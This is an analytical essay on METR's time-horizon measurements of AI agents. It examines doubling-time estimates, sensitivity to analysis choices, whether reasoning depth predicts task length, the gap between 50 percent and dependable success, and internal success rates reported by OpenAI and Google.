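The two long-run figures match partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Since 2023, the doubling time has been about 4.3 months with the new tasks and 5.4 months with the old ones.

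The models in this comparison are mostly the same, so the faster growth comes largely from the change of tasks. With the new tasks, the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. This widened the gap between the two models from 5.7 to 6.5 doublings. METR thinks that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that it is therefore estimating a slightly different quantity.

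METR also moved its tests to different software in January. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes after the move, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes. Most of these differences are probably random variation between runs, though GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software.

In the table, later starting dates also give faster growth. At 196 days per doubling, horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days they grow 6.9-fold, and at 89 days about 17-fold. The 89-day estimate uses the fewest models and the shortest period, so a few unusual results can change it most. Still, the upper limit for the doubling time since 2023 is 161 days, well below 196, so some acceleration is likely.

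### Running out of long tasks

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but their lengths are the least reliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's set, 14 of which Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally because too few tasks remained that the model could not do.

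By May the problem was worse. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR's interval for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or almost a year of progress at the rate since 2023. METR added the model to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find at least an upper limit on what the model could do, but could not find one. The results were consistent with the model being roughly on trend, and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic also suggested this. But because the test set no upper limit, it could not rule out that the model was well above the trend.

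METR responded by using longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, reports new results for public models. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes research tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

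These figures are consistent with the earlier trend. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 37 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 46 hours. The old doubling time of seven months gives 24 hours. The check is rough because the 12-hour starting point could be off by a factor of two or more.

The change in doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months is not good evidence of a new acceleration. The new figure is about 110 days, which is within the January interval of 107 to 161 days. METR also changed its tasks again, and the previous change shortened the doubling time by a fifth even though the models were mostly the same.

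### How much the analysis matters

When a model fails few of the available tasks, its horizon depends more on how researchers analyze the results. Alexander Barry examined this for METR in a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Most of the changes Barry tried in the analysis would lower the horizons of recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
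|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken term from the curve fit | down by up to 20% |
| Using other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 down by 40%, most others within 10% |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | down by 10 to 15% |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | down by perhaps 30%, with 0 to 60% possible |

METR has already made the first correction. Its fitting program had penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve slope too gently. For the strongest models, a gentler curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too high.

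Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failure on a very short task an extremely low probability, so even a few such failures flatten the fit. Without them, the curve could be steeper and cross 50 percent at a shorter task length.

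A few tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially. Leaving out all the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the five machine-learning research problems in METR's set that are from the RE-Bench test. Opus 4.6 might have seen those problems in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and the model is good at similar optimization problems elsewhere.

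Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times therefore probably include many that are shorter than listed, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam include many who were lucky. This would exaggerate the horizons of models that can do those tasks.

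Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. It often accounts for a factor of two in either direction, which METR's published intervals already include. Most of the alternative analyses give horizons within those intervals.

Lowering the newest horizons would also make growth look slightly slower. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and 35 months later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. That is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 30 percent lower, the doubling time would be 5.0 months. Barry could not rule out that correcting errors in task lengths would lower the figure by as much as 60 percent, but even then the doubling time would be only 5.7 months.

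### When more minutes do not mean more difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 models, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. They used item response theory, as Ho and colleagues did to link benchmarks, and let the relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans bend where needed to fit the data.

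Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, a model that can barely do 2-minute tasks can nearly do 30-minute ones, and a small improvement greatly increases the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

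Their model predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, though the advantage on some was too small to be certain. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, the different methods give nearly the same curves, so this problem does not bias the most recent horizons.

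Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They found that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of each model's ability almost perfectly once the two are on the same scale, with an *R*² of 0.996. Their own horizon estimates match METR's less well. METR drew a straight line through the flat stretch, and so may have measured general software ability instead of minutes.

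The flat stretch could mislead a forecast based on reasoning depth. As models crossed it, time horizons could have doubled almost four times with little change in ability, and a forecaster who compared depth with time horizon over that period would conclude that small gains in depth produce large gains in task length. There could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's data end at that length, so the data cannot show whether going from a day to a week is as hard as going from one hour to seven hours.

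Cotra doubts that the time a person takes still measures difficulty well for jobs of several weeks, because people usually break such jobs into smaller ones. If Cotra is right, the relation could flatten again.

### Growth rate and current horizon

A METR chart shows both the current time horizon and how fast it is growing, and the growth rate is more reliable. In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler tested both by allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, although they would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

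Including the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If all the human times are wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. As with Greenblatt's estimated times for math problems, an error by the same factor on every task does not change the doubling time.

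An error in the task times that grows with task length would distort the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, the times for long, hard tasks are too low relative to those for short, easy ones, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. Barry found that the times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, which suggests an error in the other direction. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody has measured them together.

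In 2025, METR made a related argument for trusting the trend. When growth is this steep, even a large error in the estimate of the current horizon changes the forecast date of a milestone fairly little. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023. An error of a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a little over 14 months.

The choice of period has a much larger effect than these measurement errors. Over the next two years, the rate since 2019 would multiply time horizons by about 13, the rate since 2023 by about 48, and the rate since 2024 by nearly 300. The rate since 2023 is the most reasonable for a forecast, since it leaves out the oldest models but still covers enough newer ones for METR to give an interval. That interval puts the doubling time between 107 and 161 days, which would mean an increase of between 23-fold and 113-fold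 over the two years.

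## Converting reasoning depth into task length

Predicting the time horizon from reasoning depth requires a stable relation between the two. The forecast's fourth premise, that depth limits the length of work an agent can finish, gives a reason to expect one. Long tasks are clearly harder for agents than short ones, but that alone does not show that depth is the reason.

### Small gains in step accuracy

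The main argument for the premise comes from Sinha and colleagues. Their formula for reliable depth, which assumes a constant step accuracy *p* and no repaired mistakes, also gives the accuracy an agent needs to complete *H* steps half the time:

*p* = 2^(−1/*H*)

The table follows this through eight doublings of task length.

| Steps completed half the time | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the previous row | Errors per 1,000 steps |
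|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | | 500 |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 points | 293 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 | 159 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 | 83 |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 | 42 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 | 21 |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 128 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 256 | 99.7% | 0.3 | 3 |

Doubling task length from 1 step to 2 requires a gain of 20.7 percentage points in single-step accuracy, while doubling it from 128 to 256 requires 0.3. Scores on a single-step test would therefore appear to stall in the high nineties while the length of task an agent could finish kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how METR's exponential trend can coexist with diminishing returns on short benchmarks.

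The arithmetic is right, but as the last column shows, each doubling of task length beyond the first few rows requires the error rate to fall by half. Exponential growth in task length therefore requires an exponential fall in the error rate, and the formula gives no reason to expect one. If the error rate stopped falling at 1 percent, the agent would remain limited to tasks of about 69 steps.

The formula also ignores whether the steps depend on one another. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with four unrelated repairs to make, each with an 80 percent chance of success. It completes all four 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), the same as if each repair depended on the one before. So the argument links task length to reliability per step, and depth matters separately only if steps that build on earlier work are harder than steps that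 don't.

There is some evidence that agents' earlier mistakes make their later work less reliable. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test with 100 chains of related software bugs. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures on three older benchmarks and estimated that earlier mistakes had led to further ones in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). Agents clearly do worse when they depend on their earlier work, but working in a codebase they have already damaged is a different problem from following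 a long chain of inferences.

### Length without depth

If a person can solve a math problem in an hour and its solution has an inference depth of 20, a thousand unrelated problems like it would take that person 1,000 hours, but the depth would still be 20. If each problem depended on the answer to the previous one, the depth would be 20,000, and the work would still take 1,000 hours.

This is why METR does not count the unrelated problems as a 1,000-hour task, or a search for facts hidden in ten million words as a long one. But even with easily split jobs left out, a ten-hour task might consist mostly of separate pieces that come together only at the end, rather than one long chain of steps.

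Peng and colleagues propose describing each task with two numbers: the number of separately checkable stages and the length of the longest chain of stages that depend on one another. Renaming a hundred unrelated items in a program has many stages, but almost none depend on each other. Changing a database's structure and then the storage code, interface and client program that rely on it has only four stages, but they form a single chain. Both numbers depend on how one divides the work, much as inference depth depends on the list of rules.

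An agent can also run for a very long time without reasoning deeply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, where runs exceed 20 million tokens but the individual decisions are simple.

### How much long work is sequential

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this for tasks in a terminal, a text window where an agent types commands and reads the output. It defines a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next commands. The researchers estimated depth by giving agents a stated limit of 1 to 80 turns and recording the smallest limit at which either of two models passed.

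One study tested 734 tasks from six existing collections. Among the computer-generated tasks that the models could solve, 94 percent needed no more than three turns. In many of them, the agent issued every command at once and never read the output. Without a limit on turns, agents often take many more than they need, so counting the turns they take makes such tasks look longer than they are.

Even so, a task's depth and amount of work together predicted its difficulty better than the amount of work alone. The team also built 105 tasks with more work and more depth than those in any of the six collections. None of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of them. This is the best evidence for the premise because it suggests that sequential structure itself adds difficulty.

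But a turn is not an inference step, since a model can make many inferences in one turn or hardly any. In Huang, Hua and colleagues' deep tasks, the agent usually needs another turn because it has to look up something it could not have worked out by reasoning, such as the default settings of a particular software version. It could therefore take 40 turns in sequence while making only a few inferences in each.

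METR's typical long task, in which each fix to a complex system exposes a new problem, may be similar. The fixes have to happen in order, but each new error message gives the agent a fresh starting point, so the task may need many short chains of reasoning instead of one long one. Huang, Hua and colleagues did not test METR's tasks, so their depth by this measure is unknown.

### Mistakes that do not end the task

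Real agents can run a test, see that it fails, and try again, whereas the step-accuracy argument assumes that a single error ruins the task. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measures how far agents' results depart from the formula, using chains of up to 20 dependent requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the segments when it did them separately. The formula therefore predicts a success rate of about 35 percent on a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7 percent.

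To reach 72.7 percent without repairing errors, GPT-5.5 would have needed to pass 98.4 percent of the segments. In effect, about two thirds of the expected errors did no harm. At a 98.4 percent pass rate, it could complete about 43 segments half the time, compared with 13 at its pass rate on separate segments. Better error correction could therefore triple task length without gains in step accuracy or depth. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because a chain could pass without meeting every intermediate check applied to the separate segments.

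Other tests show the opposite pattern. Peng and colleagues describe SWE-Milestone, which has 98 programming milestones from seven projects. Agents scored around 80 percent or higher when they started each milestone from a correct version of the code, but at most 38 percent when they had to continue from their own work. These are average scores, and nobody has multiplied them along each chain to see how large a drop the formula would predict. Still, errors seem to accumulate when an agent keeps building on the same code, and GPT-5.5's result on service requests doesn't rule that out.

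*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that straying from the usual sequence of tools did less harm on longer tasks and on tasks with more tools, probably because agents had more chances to recover. The correlations were weak, at −0.25 for task length and −0.30 for the number of tools. Agents repeated the failed tool call after about 47 percent of errors, whether or not they eventually succeeded.

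Retries make it risky to infer depth from an agent's record of actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an agent that keeps failing can use 80 operations on a task that needs 20. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) therefore measures length by the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need.

### What human minutes leave out

METR measures task length in human time, which also leaves out reasoning depth. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says one aim is to capture something like the number of actions a task requires, separately from the expertise it takes. Rein also describes a task that does not fit this idea well, which is to find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old method of fingerprinting data. Rein thinks its difficulty comes more from expertise than from a long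 series of actions.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes two explanations for why agents fail at tasks that take people a long time. The tasks may require an insight that the agent lacks, or they may have more steps at which something can go wrong. Greater reasoning depth would help with some failures of the first kind, and better reliability would help with the second. The time a task takes a person doesn't distinguish between the two.

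Agents and people may also need different numbers of steps for the same task. METR says that agents finish faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go where a person would build it gradually. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of about 30 minutes were almost no harder for AI than tasks of about 2 minutes.

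Reasoning depth is clearly not the limit in some kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026) about the limitations of time horizons, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Kwa also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs. The price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa does not know why the correlation is missing.

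Task length can be measured by counting the actions in a good solution instead of using human completion time. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) did this for 120 tasks from six families and tested eight models. Success was 43 points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest. According to the paper, this does not prove that length causes failure. A count of actions also does not show how many of them depend on one another.

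### Turning two growth rates into an exponent

The simplest way to convert depth into task length is to compare how fast they grow. Ward and colleagues found that the single-pass horizon doubles every 373 days, while the agent trend they compare it with doubles every 182 days. In the time that single-pass depth takes to double once, the time horizon doubles 373/182 = 2.05 times, so

time horizon ∝ (single-pass depth)^2.05

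By this calculation, doubling single-pass depth roughly quadruples the time horizon. If agents' tasks had a fixed number of dependent steps per minute of human work, the exponent would be 1. An exponent of 2 would mean that a task four times as long is only twice as deep. This is plausible because longer tasks probably contain more work that could be done in parallel.

But the exponent depends on which time-horizon trend the forecaster chooses. The last column below shows how much the time horizon would grow if single-pass depth quadrupled, which takes about two years if depth doubles every 373 days.

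| Time-horizon trend | Doubling time | Exponent | Growth if depth quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 14-fold |
| Comparison used by Ward and colleagues | 182 days | 2.0 | 17-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 52-fold |
| Latest reported rate, 3.6 months | about 110 days | 3.4 | 110-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 | 330-fold |

The exponent more than doubles across the periods, whereas a stable law connecting depth and task length would keep it about the same. It rises partly because the later time-horizon rates are still divided into a single-pass rate for the whole period since 2019. Ward and colleagues say that the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in writing. If so, the exponent would have been close to 1 before GPT-4 and much higher afterward, and an average over both periods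 would not be accurate for either.

The single-pass rate is also uncertain. Its 95 percent interval, from 167 to 691 days, allows any exponent from 0.9 to 3.8 even if the 182-day figure is exact.

Other measures of depth give very different exponents. On Baert's short programs, which come closer to counting steps, single-pass depth doubled less than once between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while time horizons doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Together, these figures imply an exponent above 9. When OpenAI's models could write out their reasoning, the length of program they could trace on LongReasonArena doubled about every three months from o1 to GPT-5. Comparing that rate with METR's trend since 2023 gives an exponent of about 0.7.

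The two series behind the original calculation also use different tasks, with short questions in one and mostly software jobs in the other. Both measure tasks in minutes, but three minutes of trivia and three minutes of debugging may involve quite different amounts of reasoning.

Even a precise exponent would add nothing to a forecast made this way. Raising the single-pass trend to the power of 2.05 reproduces the 182-day time-horizon trend used to calculate that exponent, so the forecaster could extend the time-horizon trend directly and get the same answer. Depth becomes useful only when it departs from its own trend and the time horizon later shifts in the same direction.

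### Do deeper models finish longer tasks?

GPT-6 Astra offers a rough test of this conversion. Its single-pass horizon on competition math was 8.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. With an exponent of 2.05, its time horizon as an agent should have been about 80 times as long as Sol's. If Sol's was around 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6's was in February 2026, Astra should manage tasks that take a person almost half a year. But its reported time horizon is about a work week, close to what METR's earlier trend would predict.

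Astra may have seen some of the math problems in training, but even a smaller, fivefold gain in single-pass depth would imply a 27-fold longer time horizon, or about eight work weeks. The work-week figure is second-hand and does not exclude a longer horizon. Still, the large jump in single-pass reasoning does not seem to have produced a matching jump in agent work. That makes sense if agents reason in writing on long tasks and so rarely need to do much in a single pass.

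It would be more useful to compare time horizon with depth with written reasoning, model by model. No study seems to have measured both for the same set of models and correlated them, and the few overlaps between existing tests are not encouraging. On LongReasonArena, GPT-5 could trace programs about five times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 could, but METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, about half of Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes.

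A comparison of two models is weak evidence, especially as the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and line counts are not the same as inference depth. But the comparison shows why a correlation across several years would also be weak evidence. GPT-4o was far behind both models on both tests, so adding it would make depth and time horizon appear to rise together. Almost every measure of AI ability has risen since 2024, so any two of them will correlate across generations whether or not one affects the other.

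### A study that would settle the relation

A convincing study would need about 30 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Many should have come out within a few months of one another, so that release date does not explain most of the differences between them. Nguyen and Fithian had METR results for 26 models, which is nearly enough, but those models would also need scores from the same depth test, taken both with and without written reasoning.

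The agent tasks should vary length and depth separately. Sixteen programming repairs of similar difficulty could be unrelated, or they could be arranged in four chains of four or one chain of 16, with each repair in a chain depending on the previous one. Professionals would do all three versions to check that the versions take about the same time. If depth limits agents, models that reason reliably to greater depth should have their largest advantage on the single chain and little advantage on the unrelated repairs. An equal advantage on all three would suggest that it comes from general reliability.

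Researchers should also test each repair separately, starting from correct code, and multiply the success rates to predict how often an agent would complete all 16, as Peng and colleagues recommend. In their example of four repairs, the prediction is 41 percent. If the agent completed all four in only 10 percent of runs, something else would have to explain the shortfall, such as a cluttered history or damage from the agent's own earlier changes. Repeating the task with a repaired history would help distinguish these two causes.

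The results could then test depth as a forecasting tool. For a model with release date *t*, reliable depth *d* and time horizon *h*, the researchers would fit

log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt* + *c* log₂ *d*

to the older models and use it to predict the time horizons of the newest ones. Here *c* is the exponent, estimated from differences between models instead of from two separate trends. Depth is worth including only if these predictions are more accurate than those from release date alone.

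Reasoning depth and task length could still be correlated because the same training improves both. To check this, researchers could train one copy of a model on long deductions and another on unrelated material, using the same amount of computing power. If the first copy learned to reason twice as deeply but still could not finish longer tasks, then depth was not limiting the length of tasks that model could finish.

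## Moving from 50 percent success to dependable work

Even a sound conversion from reasoning depth to task length would only give the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Unsupervised work needs a much higher success rate, which agents reach only on much shorter tasks. A forecaster must also allow for the difference between test tasks and ordinary work, which is harder to estimate and may matter more.

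### A half-life for agents

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive sample:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50 percent time horizon. This is the step-accuracy formula with minutes in place of steps. Solving for the task length at a success threshold *s* gives

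*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*s*)

The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes.

For GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. The 80 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 was also shorter than predicted, at 20 minutes rather than 30.

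The table compares Ord's model for GPT-5 with the kind of curve METR fits, drawn through GPT-5's two measured horizons.

| Success threshold | Constant risk per minute | METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 29 seconds |

GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks than it would if its risk of failure per minute were constant. Its measured horizons imply a risk of about 0.9 percent per minute for tasks up to 25 minutes, but only 0.4 percent for each minute beyond that. The drop is more likely to come from differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length than from the agent becoming more careful as it works. Some short tasks are too hard for it, and some long ones are easy.

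The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR first estimated its horizons at 14.5 hours for 50 percent success and just over an hour for 80 percent. Ord's model predicts 4 hours 40 minutes for 80 percent. Part of that gap came from the fitting mistake that METR corrected in March. METR's curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model starts to complete some very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80 percent horizon can fall even though it is no worse at any task.

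The mixture of easy and hard tasks also limits how much retries can help. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited retries would raise its success rate to only about two thirds. If every attempt instead had an independent 50 percent chance of success, seven attempts and a reliable way to recognize success would raise the rate to 99 percent. GPT-5 always succeeded on another third of the tasks, so a user who could identify those in advance could depend on it for them.

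### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

METR explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and analysis choices. Estimating a 99 percent success rate to within one percentage point takes about 380 independent tasks of similar length, while METR's January 2026 set has 228 tasks of all lengths.

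The curves in the two GPT-5 columns have the same 50 percent horizon, but their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of four. The existing data therefore do little to constrain the horizon at high reliability.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have. If so, agents will become reliable at tasks of a given length a fixed time after they reach 50 percent success on them. Under Ord's model, the 99 percent horizon must double 6.1 times to reach the current 50 percent horizon, which would take about 26 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. With GPT-5's flatter curve, it must double 8.1 times, which would take almost three years. A forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks could therefore be right for 50 percent success but two or three years too early for work that nobody checks.

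### Tidy tests and messy work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways, besides automatic scoring, in which METR itself said its tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few require careful use of a limited resource. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely causes the agent to fail. The last difference matters most for dependability, because an agent that succeeds by noticing its errors and trying again may not get a second chance in a live system.

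METR scored its original tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is too low for current agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) also found that models were improving at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves. Messiness therefore seems to shorten the horizon more than it slows the horizon's growth.

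METR found that agents also did substantially worse when human reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In one 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of 18 tasks from open-source projects, but none of its code was ready to use as submitted. Code can pass every test and still leave work for the project's maintainers because it lacks documentation or breaks the project's conventions.

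Witkin's other main objection concerns the people METR timed. On a few problems from METR's own code, staff who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Those staff might finish a "16-hour" task of this kind in between 53 minutes and 3 hours. METR also paid the contractors by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly, though it offered bonuses for speed.

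Readers of Witkin's article replied that the steady exponential growth matters more than the exact number of hours. Witkin answered that the error may vary by task, because expertise may save proportionally more time on long tasks. If so, horizons measured against experts would have grown more slowly.

### Judgment without quick feedback

In its November 2026 update, METR tried to include work that no automatic test can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

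This is likely because of how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes months to appear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said researchers need to do much more work to understand them fully.

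These results cannot be turned into a time horizon. A person might design an evaluation in a day, but if models never succeed at it, the curve for that kind of work has no 50 percent point. Greater reasoning depth might not help, because choosing a worthwhile question does not necessarily require a long chain of inferences.

Researchers at OpenAI similarly criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that agents' judgment is already improving in some areas.

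### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI developers can also measure how often agents finish the work their own staff give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described an automated classifier that judges whether an agent succeeded at a researcher's request, leaving out requests whose outcome is uncertain. Task difficulty is based on an estimate of how long a person would take. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

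OpenAI published new figures in November, this time for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough calculations that place each success rate at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
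| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

By this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly grew. The 80 percent result is fragile because it depends on extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. But it would make sense if newer agents had begun to finish some long tasks while still often failing at ordinary ones.

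In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the success rates, since an agent can sometimes complete a multi-day task and still fail most four-hour requests. For the same reason, such an announcement is little evidence of dependability.

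### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to challenge the best-known forecasts. Naam compares the companies' internal horizons at 80 percent success with two kinds of projection. One converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, into a METR-style time horizon. The other comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence.

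| Projection, at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| ECI, for the frontier on September 1 | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The September frontier projection is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by Naam's ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from the company's October success rates.

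Google's safety report for the same model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is consistent with a short horizon. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even where agents have automated parts of the work.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either projection implied. The rough calculation above supports this at 80 percent but not at 50 percent, where growth was close to METR's. OpenAI's data are therefore stronger evidence against forecasts of unsupervised work than against the time-horizon trend.

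### How much of the gap is real

Naam responds to three objections: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some requests may be impossible.

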